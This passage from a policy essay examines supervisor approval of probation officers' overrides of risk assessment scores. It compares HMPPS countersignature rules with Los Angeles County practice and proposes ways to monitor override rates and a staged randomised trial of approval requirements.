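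Managers must still countersign every OASys assessment by trainees, probation services officers who haven't finished their initial training, anyone on a performance improvement plan, and most staff in the national security division. They can add other people, such as someone returning from a long absence. Most experienced practitioners no longer need a signature, except on reports about parole or recall to prison. HMPPS expects managers to spend the time this saves discussing cases with staff. The standard for practitioners who supervise offenders in the community is six discussions a year, including two after someone has watched them at work. Regions can also audit a selection of cases.

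This directs managers' attention to the staff most likely to make beginners' mistakes. As evidence, HMPPS cites an evaluation of reflective supervision and its own consultation with staff, but no comparison of assessments with and without a countersignature. The policy also frees most long-serving staff from routine checks, though Schaefer and Williamson found them more likely to depart from their tools. This does no harm if the departures are mostly right, but if they aren't, HMPPS will have to rely on audits to find the mistakes.

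Los Angeles County, by contrast, has kept approval, and its DCFS's *Clarification on Deleting SDM Assessments* (2025) tells staff not to delete an approved assessment when a family's circumstances change. They must complete a new one and record the reason, so a reviewer can still see what the worker and supervisor believed at the time of the original.

Useful monitoring starts with the reasons practitioners give for overrides. The federal researchers used software to sort thousands of written explanations. An agency could avoid this by giving practitioners a short list of reason codes, with space for a comment. The form could also show what the score already counts. If Novak selected "drug problem", the form could show that the person already has a point for drugs and prompt her to explain what makes the problem unusual among people with that point.

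An officer's override rate is informative only after allowing for the types of case they handle. In the 2016 federal study, 77% of people convicted of sex offences had an override, compared with 5% of people convicted of drug offences. If two officers both matched these averages, one with 40 drug cases and 10 sex offence cases would override about 19% of the caseload, while one with 50 drug cases would override 5%.

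Chance also affects an officer's rate, even with a fairly large caseload. If the expected rate is 8%, an officer with 100 cases will usually have a rate between about 3% and 13%.

An agency could measure consistency directly by giving the same 50 files to several officers and asking each one separately which levels they would change. This would show whether Morris and Novak disagree about the same people, which their override rates can't show. The agency could also change only the person's race or gender in some copies of a file and see whether the answers change. As Kentucky shows, it should look for differences between offices as well as within them.

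An agency should also keep records of the override requests that supervisors refuse. If people with the same original risk level are later rearrested at about the same rate whether a supervisor approved or refused an upward override, the supervisor may not be picking out the riskier people. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people whose overrides were approved are supervised more closely.

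### A trial of approval

An agency could measure the effect of approval with a trial in stages. In the first stage, every office would keep its existing rules for six months, but officers would enter the risk level they thought was right on the computer before saying whether they wanted to request an override. This would show how often officers disagree with a score but don't request an override. All the officers would also assess the same set of test files, to measure how consistent they were with one another at the start.

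In the second stage, the agency would randomly divide its offices into two groups. Officers in both would have to give a reason for an override. In one group, a supervisor would also have to approve it, and in the other it would take effect at once. Randomising offices instead of officers makes sense because Novak would quickly learn from a colleague at the next desk how to write a successful request. To limit the risks, the trial could begin with discretionary increases of one level, and any urgent increase would take effect immediately in both groups.

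The records would distinguish the effects of requiring approval. If officers in both groups disagreed with the score equally often, but those who needed approval sought fewer overrides, the rule deterred some of them. Subtracting approvals from requests would give the number that supervisors stopped. A second round of test files would show whether officers had become more consistent. Changes in how officers scored subjective items, such as attitude to supervision, might reveal that they were avoiding the rule. These results would be available within months.

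Testing accuracy would take longer. The trial would need about 1,000 overrides from low to low/moderate in each group of offices to have roughly a four in five chance of telling a 7% arrest rate from the 12% that would justify the move. That assumes 40 offices in each group and only slight similarity between people in the same office. At the federal system's pace of about 1,000 such overrides a year, enrolling enough people would take about two years, and following them up would take two more.

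If the second stage caused no obvious harm, a third could extend the trial to downward overrides and larger increases. The agency could also test an approval process in which the supervisor chooses a risk level based on the file before seeing the officer's request. This would take more of the supervisor's time, and the trial would show whether it led to better decisions than an ordinary signature.
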